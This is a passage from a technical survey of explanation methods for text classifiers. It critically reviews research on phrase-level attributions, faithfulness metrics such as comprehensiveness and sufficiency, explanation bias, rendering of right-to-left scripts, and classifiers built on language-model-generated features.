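| Agreement with people on pairs (0–100) | – | 21.3 | 32.0 |
| The same for random choices | – | 14.0 | 24.5 |
| Help in predicting the model (F1 points gained) | 3.1 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Complexity (lower is simpler) | 2.33 | 2.63 | 2.23 |

Sun and colleagues measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency by whether the predicted label changed, not by how far the model's confidence fell. Phrase pairs never scored best on comprehensiveness, and the sentences about walking and running suggest why. With a limit of four words, deleting "women", "men", "running" and "walking" would remove both contradictions. Deleting "Two women" and "Two men" also uses four words but leaves the contradiction between running and walking.

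Keeping only those two phrases, on the other hand, gives the model two coherent fragments that still contradict each other. Sun and colleagues attribute the phrase pairs' success on sufficiency to this coherence. But on FEVER, where the texts are longer, single words consistently beat random choices on sufficiency, while phrase pairs and word pairs often did not. Ray Choudhury and colleagues had found a similar split with attention-based phrase pairs, which were often sufficient but less comprehensive than random phrases.

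Phrase pairs also agreed well with people's choices, but on a measure much like the one in ERASER, they scored only 2.5 points higher than random phrases, which scored 71.0. Single words scored below random words in 10 of the 12 comparisons. As with the newsgroup headers, that is not necessarily a fault. The low scores for agreement on pairs mean that the explanations often found words that people considered important but did not connect them as people did.

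The phrases that people mark are also an imprecise standard. Ray Choudhury and colleagues had three annotators mark related phrases in each of 7,071 examples from the two datasets. For the longer phrases in SNLI, all three chose exactly the same pair in about a quarter of cases. When any shared word in both phrases counted as a match, agreement rose to 65%. The annotators mostly agreed on which parts of the sentences were related, but agreed less on where each phrase began and ended.

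### Predicting the model, and complexity

Sun and colleagues tested whether explanations help predict a model's labels by training a second network of the same type to reproduce them, once from the text alone and once with the explanation added. When symbols in the text marked the explanation, phrase pairs gave the largest gain in 10 of the 12 comparisons, although the number is nine in the paper's summary. When the explanation came after the text, they did so in 8. The largest gain overall, 8.3 points, came from single words scored with Shapley values.

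The second network stands in for a person, and Sun and colleagues cite earlier evidence that results from such networks correlate with how useful explanations are to people. They also argue that highlights can't give away the answer, because they contain only words from the text. But the choice of words depends on the model's prediction, so the second network could learn which patterns of highlights go with which labels. It could then predict the label even if the highlights didn't describe the model's reasoning, as with the imaginary system that highlights punctuation when it is wrong. Sun and colleagues don't report results with random highlights for this test. Those results would at least have shown how much highlighting helps regardless of which words are chosen.

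Complexity is the entropy of the scores,

$$C=-\sum_i P_i\ln P_i$$

where *P* is an item's share of the total importance. Ten equally important items give 2.30. If one of the ten has 90% of the importance and the others share the rest equally, the result is 0.54. By this measure, phrase pairs are slightly simpler than single words. However, the formula counts a phrase pair as one item however long it is. In the FEVER annotations, the longer contradictory phrases averaged 6.5 words each, so a reader would have to take in about 13 words for one such item.

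Sun and colleagues conclude that phrase pairs are the best of the three on most measures. But single words are the better choice for comprehensiveness, which matters most to someone looking for everything that influenced a prediction. The experiment covers only small models and two-part inputs, so it doesn't show which unit suits a restaurant review.

Later work in the thesis suggests that the best unit depends on the task. Sun and co-workers used highlights to guide a model that writes explanations in full sentences. On SNLI examples, word pairs and phrase pairs improved the faithfulness of these explanations more than single words did. When the task was to choose which of two statements makes sense, single words worked best, perhaps because relations between the two parts of the input mattered less. In a fact-checking experiment, explanations that stayed close to the extracted phrase pairs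 were more faithful, but people found a looser version more helpful. The thesis suggests that the phrase pairs left out context that readers needed.

### N-gram detectors inside a neural network

The phrases in these experiments come from scores calculated after the prediction, but some classifiers use phrases as features from the start. In 2018, convolutional networks were a common neural design for text. They move a set of filters along the text. Each filter scores every sequence of, for example, three words, and only its highest-scoring sequence counts towards the decision. Researchers therefore described the filters as n-gram detectors, each responding to one family of similar phrases.

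Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, found this description too simple, because a filter always passes on its best match, even if nothing in the text matches well. They set a minimum score for each filter and discarded matches below it. On film reviews, this removed about 44% of the values passed on, and accuracy rose slightly. An explanation that lists every filter's best match would therefore include many phrases that contribute almost nothing.

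A filter's score for a phrase is the sum of a separate score for each word in its position. "Poorly designed junk" scored 7.31 on one filter, of which "poorly" contributed 5.47, "designed" 0.97 and "junk" 0.87. So a feature that looks like a phrase can depend mainly on one word. One filter can also respond to several unrelated groups of phrases. In a network trained on reviews of electronics, most of the top phrases for one filter ended in words such as "perfect" or "invaluable", but "works as good" and "still holding strong" also scored highly because of their other words. Naming this filter after its top phrase would therefore give low description accuracy.

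Such a filter must score "not good" as the sum of the scores for its two words, but it can still handle negation by giving "not" such a low score in the first position that other phrases in the text score higher. Jacovi and colleagues found that filters often suppress negated versions of the phrases they detect, which a list of top-scoring phrases would not show.

Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020), in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, object that low-scoring phrases still influence the decision. They also note that the 2018 method works only if a single layer follows the filters, and doesn't account for several filters selecting the same phrase. Their alternative finds the phrases that support the predicted class. A set of these is sufficient if the label stays the same when the other supporting phrases are suppressed but all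 the opposing ones remain. Keeping the opposing phrases makes this a harder test than ordinary sufficiency, which removes both supporting and opposing evidence. A phrase is necessary if suppressing it changes the label.

### One exact weight for each phrase

Singh and colleagues wanted a classifier in which phrases have weights as easy to inspect as those of a linear classifier. Their method, Emb-GAM (Aug-GAM in later versions of the paper), deals with rare phrases by using what a language model has already learned about them. It runs each n-gram through the language model by itself and obtains an embedding *φ*. It then adds the embeddings of all the n-grams in the text and multiplies the total by one vector of weights *w*:

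$$\text{logit}=\beta+w^{\top}\sum_i\phi(x_i)=\beta+\sum_i w^{\top}\phi(x_i)$$

The second form of the equation shows that the classifier is linear. Each phrase *x* has one fixed weight, *w* multiplied by its embedding, and *β* is a constant. After training, the classifier is a list of phrases with their weights and doesn't need the language model. With BERT embeddings, it learns only the 768 weights in *w* for a two-class task, however many phrases the texts contain. It can also calculate a weight for a phrase that never occurred in training.

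The four test sets were financial news, two collections of film reviews and tweets labelled by emotion:

| Classifier | Financial news (%) | Rotten Tomatoes (%) | SST2 (%) | Emotion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain n-gram counts | 85.0 | 75.0 | 82.8 | 89.0 |
| N-grams with TF-IDF | 84.9 | 75.9 | 83.4 | 89.2 |
| BERT embeddings of single words | 86.4 | 76.8 | 81.7 | 87.2 |
| Emb-GAM | 92.8 | 81.6 | 86.9 | 89.5 |
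| Fine-tuned BERT | 98.0 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

The comparison with single-word embeddings is the most informative, because both classifiers take their features from BERT and differ only in the size of the unit. Using phrases instead of single words raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points, but the accuracy of plain n-gram classifiers levelled off or fell when Singh and colleagues added longer sequences. Emb-GAM was still 4 to 6 points less accurate than the full BERT, because it treats each phrase separately, while in BERT any word can change the effect of any other. When Emb-GAM classified the half of the texts on which it was most confident and BERT classified the rest, accuracy was on average only half a point below BERT's.

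The weights mostly make sense to a reader. In a version trained on single words and word pairs, "not very" had a negative weight and "without resorting" a positive one. This version also gave a sensible weight to "not very amusing", although it had not been trained on three-word phrases. The weights for single words and word pairs had a rank correlation of 0.63 with people's ratings of the same words and pairs, compared with 0.39 for a plain n-gram classifier.

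A 20-word review contains up to 57 overlapping units of one to three words. To know what "not very amusing" contributed in total, a reader would need the weights for the whole phrase, "not very", "very amusing" and the three single words. The weights are exact, but nothing explains why BERT's embedding of a phrase led to a particular weight. The method also worked considerably better when BERT was first fine-tuned on the task, so the simple classifier depends on first training a complicated one.

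### Word pieces

Singh and colleagues split their texts into whole words to keep the n-grams readable. Transformers usually split rarer words into pieces, so an explanation might score the "un", "read" and "able" in "unreadable" separately. A high score for "read" would be misleading, because the text doesn't contain that word. Many programs add up the scores of the pieces to get one score for the word.

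Adding up the scores of a word's pieces may not give the score that the whole word would have received. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a text contains two particular words and 0 otherwise, and the tokenizer splits the first word into two pieces but keeps the second whole. The output is 1 only when all three pieces are present, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The first word then gets a total of 2/3 and the second gets 1/3, only because the tokenizer split the first. If the explanation had treated each word as one unit, both would have received 1/2.

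### Scores that readers can't read

Correct scores for whole words can be useless if the program displays the words incorrectly. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, studied this problem in Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, which are read from right to left. SHAP and LIME display their words and scores using Matplotlib, a general plotting program that drew the letters of these languages from left to right until June 2026. It also failed to join letters in Urdu, Arabic and Persian, where a letter's shape depends on its neighbours.

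To measure the damage, Zia and Malik trained simple word-based classifiers to detect hateful or offensive posts and took 200 words or two-word phrases per language from the classifiers' explanations. They drew each one as it would appear in a chart, read the image with text-recognition software and compared the result with the original. The character error rate is the number of single-letter changes needed to correct the result, divided by the length of the original, so a rate of 0 means the software recovered the text perfectly.

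| Language | Default, old Matplotlib | Workaround, old Matplotlib | Default, new Matplotlib | Workaround, new Matplotlib | SHAP-RTL, either version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 | 0.013 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 | 0.009 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 | 0.136 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 | 0.361 |

The usual workaround replaces letters with ready-joined forms and reverses their order before plotting. It failed for Urdu even in the old version of Matplotlib because the font, in the sloping Nastaliq style that Urdu readers expect, didn't contain those forms. The new version puts the letters in the right order by itself, so it reverses the text a second time. A program that used the workaround would therefore produce unreadable charts after an update, without any error message.

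Zia and Malik's solution, SHAP-RTL, draws each label separately, using software and a font suited to the language, then places it on the chart as an image. This doesn't change the importance scores or their order. The remaining errors for Hebrew and Urdu come largely from the recognition software, which had similar or higher error rates on larger reference images.

With the new Matplotlib, the default display is about as accurate as SHAP-RTL if the user supplies the right font. SHAP-RTL chooses the font automatically and works with both versions of Matplotlib, but users can't search its labels and screen readers can't read them. The charts also still run from left to right. SHAP-RTL needs whole words, because a piece cut from an Arabic-script word has no correct form of its own. Zia and Malik tested whether software could recover the words, but have not yet tested whether native speakers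 understand the explanations better.

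## Word scores tested on text that carries no signal

Word scores can mislead if the method that produces them gives certain words high scores regardless of what the classifier does. This bias is hard to detect on real text. When LIME listed "and" among the top words for the burrito review, the preference could have come from LIME or from the classifier. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, made the source easier to identify by training classifiers on texts whose labels are unrelated to the words or their order.

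### Twenty tokens and a random label

Each text has 20 tokens and a label chosen at random. In the first dataset, the tokens are "table", "the" and full stops, in random order. The second uses only full stops and commas. In the third, every text contains the same distinct punctuation marks, once each, and only their order varies. Because the labels are random, nothing learned from the 8,000 training texts in each dataset can help classify its 1,000 test texts, and the classifiers' F1 scores were between 0.33 and 0.55.

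Kamp and colleagues trained BERT and ModernBERT, its 2024 successor, ten times each with different random starts. They then applied LIME, a version of SHAP, plain gradients, integrated gradients, and the last two multiplied by the input. For each test text they recorded only the token with the highest score. Without any bias, each of the 20 positions should hold that token in 5% of texts. To measure the departure from this, they used the Jensen-Shannon distance between the observed shares *P* and equal shares *U*:

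$$JS(P,U)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i U_i\log_2\frac{U_i}{M_i}}$$

where *M* is the average of *P* and *U*. The distance runs from 0 to 1. A method that chose one position in 10% of texts and spread the rest evenly would score 0.08, and one that chose the same position in three texts out of four would score 0.65. Chance alone would give about 0.02 here. The same formula, applied to kinds of token instead of positions, measures lexical bias.

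| Method | Position bias, full stops and commas: BERT | ModernBERT | Lexical bias, different punctuation marks: BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Plain gradients | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Gradients times input | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

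Plain gradients had the strongest position bias in five of the six combinations of dataset and model. With ModernBERT on full stops and commas, they mostly highlighted the beginning of the text. ModernBERT, the newer model, had less position bias than BERT in 13 of 18 comparisons but more lexical bias in 15 of 18. On the different punctuation marks, its average position bias was only 0.06 and its average lexical bias 0.29, so its explanations tended to highlight certain marks wherever they appeared.

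### Where the preference comes from

The simplest explanation is that the methods assign importance where there is none, but the network itself may also be biased. A network trained on random labels still turns each text into a probability, and its starting weights may make it slightly more sensitive to the first token than to the others. A method that then picks the first token would be faithful to that network. Kamp and colleagues found that the preferences differed between random starts by more than chance would explain, which suggests that part of the bias comes from the trained model.

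The model can't be the only source of bias, since the six methods disagreed about the same trained networks. In all six combinations, the method whose choice of positions differed most from the others' was also the furthest from equal shares. The same was true for kinds of token in four of the six. Disagreement with other methods may therefore be a useful warning sign of bias, although an unbiased method would also stand out if all the others shared a bias.

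Kamp and colleagues then tested real sentences, using classifiers trained to decide whether a text describes causes and effects. Each text had three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and appeared in all six possible orders. The classifiers had F1 scores above 0.98. If order made no difference, the highest-scoring word should fall equally often in the first, second and third sentence. For BERT it fell somewhat more often in the last, especially in texts without causal statements. For ModernBERT the bias on those texts was only 0.01 to 0.03. The position preferences were thus much weaker than on text that carries no signal, and BERT's may reflect a real reliance on the last sentence.

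Some word will top a ranked list even when no word matters. Unless an explanation also shows how large the scores are, readers can't tell from it whether the classifier is good or has failed.

### Why the deletion tests missed it

Kamp and colleagues found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the deletion tests described in the first section, did not reveal that plain gradients were the most biased method. On the different punctuation marks, every method scored between −0.07 and 0.01 on both measures, and plain gradients scored 0.00. A score of 0.00 is usually read as a perfect result for sufficiency and a complete failure for comprehensiveness.

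Scores near zero are reasonable for a model that barely reacts to its input, because removing even the top token changes almost nothing. Kamp and colleagues suggest using such scores to check the model instead of the explanation. However, the paper describes both measures as tracking the probability of the true label. If so, an average near zero was almost guaranteed, even if deletions strongly affected the model's predictions, because the labels are random and a deletion would raise the probability of the true label about as often as it lowered it. Tracking the probability of the predicted label would have been a better test.

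Sufficiency is also hard to interpret when the text does carry signal. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) examined words that people had marked as reasons for a label, and found that good sufficiency scores did not predict whether training on those words would improve a classifier. The scores reflected how the rest of the text affected the prediction. Sufficiency scores can be used to rank two methods on the same texts, but a single value such as 0.10 has no clear meaning.

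### Three explanations and three winners

Faithfulness measures can rank explanations in opposite orders, even for the same text and model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, which measures whether the scores predict the effect of changing the input.

In their example, a model gives a four-feature input a score of 20. Treat the features as words. Deleting only the first word lowers the score by 12, only the second by 3, only the third by 2 and only the fourth by 1. If *d* is the actual drop for each word and *φ* the drop that the explanation gives, then

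$$\text{infidelity}=\frac14\sum_{j=1}^{4}(\phi_j-d_j)^2$$

Explanation A gives the four words 12, 3, 2 and 1, so its infidelity is 0. Explanation C gives them 2, 1, 4 and 3, so its infidelity is (100 + 4 + 4 + 4)/4 = 28, which is much worse.

For comprehensiveness, one deletes each explanation's top two words. A's are the first and second, and without them the score falls from 20 to 6, a drop of 14. C's are the third and fourth, and without them the score falls to 1, a drop of 19. C now wins, although A was exactly right about every single word. The third and fourth words can stand in for each other, so deleting either one does little and deleting both does great damage. A third explanation, B, wins on sufficiency:

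| Explanation | Scores for the four words | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree because some words change each other's effect, as "not" and "good" do. If each word added a fixed amount to the score, then for any two sets of equal size, both measures would rank the set with the larger total higher.

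### The choices behind a measure

Shanklin and colleagues show that eight published measures follow the same three steps: choose texts to compare with the original, judge how the model responds to each, and combine the judgments into one number. The choice made at any of these steps can reverse a ranking.

A metric may use a single text with the top words removed, or many texts with different words removed. The result in the example above depends on this choice, since infidelity was computed only from single deletions and comprehensiveness only from the deletion of one pair. The metric may measure the drop in confidence, or the gap between the predicted and actual drops. These measurements can be averaged, or a correlation can be used instead. Multiplying explanation A's scores by ten would leave their correlation with the actual drops perfect but raise infidelity from 0 to about 3,200.

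Measures with the same name can also differ. If deleting the top words lowers confidence from 0.99 to 0.51 in a two-class task, the original version of comprehensiveness gives 0.48. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which compares words and phrases, uses a label-based version that gives 0 because the predicted label doesn't change. Higher sufficiency scores are better in that paper, whereas lower scores are better in the original version. Sarpong and Commey also list a check of whether the scores add up to the change in the model's output. Integrated gradients pass it by design, up to rounding, so passing doesn't show whether they favour certain positions.

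Shanklin and colleagues conclude that no measure is the correct one in general, because "be faithful" does not specify what an explanation means. Highlighting two words could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. A developer looking for a spurious feature needs to test whether the prediction depends on the words. Shanklin and colleagues explain convincingly why the measures differ, but they assume that the model's outputs on the altered texts are worth comparing.

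### The objection to deleted words

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, challenge that assumption. As Camburu noted, texts with missing words can be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. Earlier critics said one can't tell whether confidence falls because information is gone or because the text looks strange. Hase and colleagues think this objection is too weak, since for a given trained model the deletion undoubtedly caused the fall. They object instead that people expect an explanation to show what the model learned from data, and the model did not learn from data how to treat such texts.

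They illustrate this with a BERT trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To find the importance of "wonderful", they replace it with a special mask token, which leaves an input that never occurred in training. Suppose two training runs both give "wonderful" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask 0.50 and the other 0.90. The word's importance is the drop in probability, so it is 0.45 in the first run and 0.05 in the second. This difference comes from the random initialization, since both runs learned the same thing about the word.

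Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words by using each to remove random words and measuring how much accuracy fell. Accuracy fell least when they replaced words with the mask token or blocked the network's attention to them. Cutting words out of the text, as ERASER does, was up to 4.7 points worse than the best method, and filling the gaps with plausible words from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse. The same explanation can therefore get a different score depending on how the words are removed.

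As a remedy, they added an incomplete copy of every training text, with the same label but only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its words. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on incomplete texts.

Retraining the models changed the faithfulness scores a great deal. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52.0 to 36.3 on a scale where 100 is a complete loss of confidence. LIME beat integrated gradients on both measures in all five datasets of the main comparison, before and after retraining, but the gap always narrowed. The objection also affects rankings. On SNLI, Anchors had better sufficiency than LIME with ordinary models (11.9 against 20.0, where lower is better) but worse with the retrained ones (31.0 against 27.1).

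The experiment also showed that the measures are easy to satisfy. A search that tried random sets of words and kept the one with the best sufficiency beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons. Anyone who chooses explanations by a faithfulness measure needs a different measure to evaluate them.

### Retraining after removal

Another response is to retrain the model without the top-ranked features, as in the first section, although this tests a new model instead of the one being explained. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this method for images and called it ROAR (remove and retrain). Accuracy fell far more without retraining than with it, which suggests that unfamiliar inputs caused much of the drop.

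Writers repeat themselves, which complicates the test for text. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", an explanation may correctly rank "great" first. But if "great" is masked everywhere, a new model can stay accurate by learning from "liked", so the correct explanation appears to fail. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, solved this by masking a tenth of the words at a time, then retraining the model and recalculating the scores after each round. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should rank "liked" first.

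Each method's score measures how much faster accuracy fell than with random masking. A score of 0 means no difference, and 100 means the method removed everything useful in its first step. On SNLI, integrated gradients scored 56.7 for RoBERTa and −13.9 for an LSTM. On a set of artificial reasoning questions, integrated gradients scored −27.9 for RoBERTa. No method was best throughout, so a good result on one task is weak evidence that a method will do well on another.

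Masking words before retraining also creates a new clue. If an explanation attributes negative labels to the word "bad", masking removes it mainly from negative reviews. The reviews that still contain "bad" are then mostly positive, and the retrained model can learn to associate the word with positive labels. This may raise accuracy, which makes the explanation look less faithful than it was.

### Models trained to accept masked words

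Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea of training on incomplete texts by leaving half of each training batch intact and masking anywhere from none to all of the words in the other half. RoBERTa lost no accuracy on 16 datasets, though training took about twice as long. Ordinary RoBERTa models did worse on fully masked texts than always guessing the most common class would, a clear sign that they could not handle such input. The new models did not have this problem. A statistical test also found masked texts consistent with the new models' training data, except in a few fully masked datasets, although such a test can't prove that they are.

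This approach tests the same model that people will use, without retraining it for each explanation. On film reviews, methods that mask words to find their importance scored highest, as expected, since the test also masks words. A model that must often classify half a text may learn to rely on several clues where an ordinary model would use one, so the results may not apply to ordinary models. The approach is also unavailable to someone who has to explain an existing classifier and can't train it differently.

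For that situation, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the model alone and correct its outputs. They noticed that removing features often pushes predictions towards one class. A classifier of brain scans, for example, says "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the image are black, even with the tumour in full view. If *z* is the list of the model's class scores, the corrected list is

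$$R(z)=Wz+b$$

They choose *W* and *b* so that predictions on incomplete inputs match those on the originals as often as possible. With two classes, *W* and *b* together contain only six numbers.

The correction reduced the shift towards one class on medical images, exam questions and tables of patient data, often by more than retraining did. But it can only undo a general shift, so two incomplete texts with the same class scores still have the same scores after correction, even if only one has lost its evidence. The evidence that LIME and SHAP explanations improved comes from the brain scans, so the benefit for word scores is less certain.

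### Pruned models

If faithfulness scores measured only the quality of explanations, they should change little when a model keeps giving nearly the same answers. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of pruning a transformer's attention layers to reduce the computation it needs. They removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, starting with the layers that changed their input least. On eight datasets, they compared accuracy with the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of LIME and SHAP explanations.

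Accuracy usually changed little for the first eight layers, but the faithfulness scores could change abruptly. These are LIME's results for Llama-3 on BoolQ:

| Attention layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.823 | 0.336 | 0.116 |
| 16 | 0.807 | 0.373 | 0.110 |

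After one layer was removed, the explanations appeared much worse on both measures, but after three more were removed, the scores had almost recovered. Accuracy did not reflect either change. On film reviews, by contrast, Llama-3's accuracy fell from 0.776 to 0.491, about the level of guessing, while comprehensiveness rose from 0.105 to 0.238.

Tropeano and colleagues conclude that pruning made explanations less faithful in 67 of 80 cases. Some of this may reflect lower confidence, since they point out that a less confident model tends to get lower values on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The small classifier from the first section shows why. Halving all its weights changes neither the labels nor each word's share of the total, but deleting "not" now lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.36 instead of 0.64. A fall in confidence therefore looks like a loss of faithfulness on comprehensiveness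 and a gain on sufficiency, where lower is better. The two measures often did fall together. On one set of science questions, for example, Qwen-3 8B went from 0.214 to 0.151 on comprehensiveness and from 0.136 to 0.086 on sufficiency. The one-layer result for Llama-3 needs another explanation, because the two measures moved in opposite directions.

Pruning also made confidence less reliable. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Tropeano and colleagues sorted predictions into ten bands of confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. Pruning widened this gap in 31 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, often without a matching fall in accuracy. Deletion tests measure differences in confidence, so comparing their results across models with different calibration is risky. Comparing each model's explanations with random words on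 the same model would remove some of the problem.

Agreement between LIME's top words and the words people had marked stayed fairly stable throughout, so someone who judged the pruned models by whether the highlights looked sensible would have noticed little difference.

### Which problems belong to words

Position bias affects only features that have a position in the text, unlike average word length or a count of nouns. The mask token, the choice between deleting a word and masking it, and the preference for certain punctuation marks are also specific to text.

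The other difficulties apply to any kind of feature. Sridhar and colleagues found the same shift towards one class in tables of patient data, where removing a feature meant setting it to its average. Using a classifier's own handling of missing values sometimes made the shift worse. Setting a latent feature to zero can likewise put a network in a state that no text produces. ROAR fails when features are redundant, whether they are two words or two measures of sentence length, and a change in confidence affects every deletion test.

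Conflicts over which features are important also arise outside text classification. Shanklin and colleagues describe a loan application in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the score for default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between the first two features, 2 each, so a letter giving the two main reasons for refusal would list late payments and enquiries. But correcting an error in either of the first two features would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the reasons in the letter.

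A linear classifier with hand-made features needs no post-hoc method, but its weights can still reflect accidents of the training data. The no-signal test would work for this classifier too. One could shuffle the difficulty labels of the CEFR sentences, retrain many times and see whether character count still tended to rank first.

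## Yes-or-no features written by a language model

A fixed rule can count long words, but it can't tell whether a reviewer praises the staff, because people express praise in too many ways. A language model can answer that question for every review in a collection, and a linear classifier can then learn a weight for the answer. These features can capture meaning that no word count would, but they put a neural network between the text and the linear classifier.

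### Ten features, revised fifteen times

Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, built classifiers of this kind with ten features each. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, both wrote the features and answered them. The procedure has five steps:

1. The language model receives a description of the task, the possible labels and some labelled examples, and writes ten features. One of those for recognising emotions is "Contains anxiety/worry-related words: nervous, worried, anxious, scared, terrified".
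2. A separate prompt contains one text and the ten features, and the model returns ten ones and zeros.
3. A logistic regression learns the weights from these answers. Five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four fifths of the training texts and tests on the remaining fifth, gives the set of features a score.
4. The language model receives the weights, the share of yes answers in each class, the change in accuracy without each feature, and examples of misclassified texts. It writes a new set, keeping the features with the largest weights word for word.
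5. If the new set scores higher, it replaces the old one. If not, it joins a list of rejected sets that the language model sees in the next round.

Butler and colleagues ran 15 rounds per task. Ten rounds on 500 texts take about 5,000 calls to the language model, but the finished classifier needs only one call per text, the same as asking the model directly for a label.

The errors can lead to more specific features. In the emotion task, the answer to "Presence of exclamation marks" was yes for texts in several classes, so the feature did little to separate them. The language model replaced it with a feature about concrete threats, meant to identify anger.

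The final set is also the best of up to 16 attempts, so comparing it with the first set doesn't show that the errors caused the improvement. Barlier and Skrlj (2026), in *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*, ran the missing control. Their features could take several values, and their three datasets had 60,000 to 80,000 rows each. They gave the language model pairs of items that the classifier had ranked in the wrong order in one version of the loop, and the best features so far but no errors in the other.

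After 15 rounds, the version that showed the errors was ahead on all three datasets. On Amazon book reviews, where Barlier and Skrlj call the gain particularly notable, its AUC (the chance that a random positive item ranks above a random negative one) was 0.0052 higher. It matched the other version's final result after three rounds on the book reviews and after four on crowdfunding projects. Showing the errors therefore saved a lot of computation but made little difference to the final results.

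### What a hundred test texts can show

Butler and colleagues used 500 texts per task, 400 for training and 100 for testing, and repeated the evaluation with three random splits. AG News contains news items on four topics, and GoEmotions contains online comments in seven emotion classes. HELOC contains credit reports written out as text and is used to predict who is at risk of default. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over the three splits.

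| Task | Words with TF-IDF | First ten features | Revised ten features | Language model asked for the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 80.0 ± 4.1 | 82.7 ± 0.5 | 81.3 ± 2.6 | 89.7 ± 1.2 |
| GoEmotions | 31.3 ± 8.2 | 34.7 ± 6.2 | 41.0 ± 1.6 | 38.7 ± 3.7 |
| HELOC | 62.3 ± 6.0 | 65.3 ± 5.7 | 69.0 ± 2.2 | 50.7 ± 1.7 |

Each accuracy rests on 300 classifications. Revision gained 19 correct answers on GoEmotions and 11 on HELOC, and lost 4 on AG News. If two methods have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *n* texts each, the standard error of the difference is roughly

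$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For the first and revised features on HELOC, this gives a standard error of 3.8 points, about the same as the difference of 3.7 points. A difference should be about twice its standard error before anyone relies on it.

By that standard, three findings about the revised features are established. They do worse than direct classification on AG News (by 8.4 points, with a standard error of 2.9), better than direct classification on HELOC (by 18.3, with a standard error of 3.9), and better than TF-IDF on GoEmotions (by 9.7, with a standard error of 3.9). The results don't establish that revision helps on any single task or on average, where the gain is 2.9 points with a standard error of about 2.1. The revised features' lead of 2.3 points over direct classification on GoEmotions is a difference of seven texts.

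All the methods classified the same texts, so comparing their predictions text by text could detect smaller differences, but Butler and colleagues don't report how often the methods disagreed. They also don't say whether the search had already used some of the test texts. If all three splits come from the same 500 texts, the test sets contain only about 244 different texts, and the search also used many of these to select the features.

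The cross-validation scores are a further reason for caution. On GoEmotions they rose by 10 to 12 points with the first accepted revision, but test accuracy ultimately rose by 6.3 points. Choosing the highest of several scores favours feature sets that scored well by chance, which could account for part of that gap. For AG News, Butler and colleagues report both that no later set improved on the first and that revision replaced nine of its ten features. If no later set was better, the first and final sets should be the same, and revision did not cause the drop from 82.7% to 81.3%.

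### Credit reports as text

When asked for the label on HELOC, the language model did no better than chance, with an accuracy of 50.7% on two equally common classes. It called 81% of applicants "at risk", including 80 to 84% of those who were and 74 to 86% of those who were not. The overall accuracy is enough to show that the classifier failed, although Butler and colleagues argue that it hides the failure and that the readable features expose it. Accuracy does not show that most of the answers were the same, but counting the predicted labels would show this for any classifier, readable or not.

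The revised features for this task are mostly numerical thresholds. The one with the largest weight, 0.652, is "Net Fraction Of Revolving Burden > 40", which concerns the share of available credit an applicant is using. An applicant could check this against the credit report and dispute a wrong answer, which is an advantage over an unnamed latent feature. But the table gives only the sizes of the weights, so readers have to infer from the wording which way each feature pushed the decision.

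A line of code could check whether a number exceeds 40 without making mistakes, so this doesn't require a language model. The feature would then be an ordinary hand-made one that a language model suggested. Butler and colleagues don't include the natural comparison, a linear classifier trained on the original numbers. TF-IDF is a weak baseline here because it treats "41" and "42" as unrelated words.

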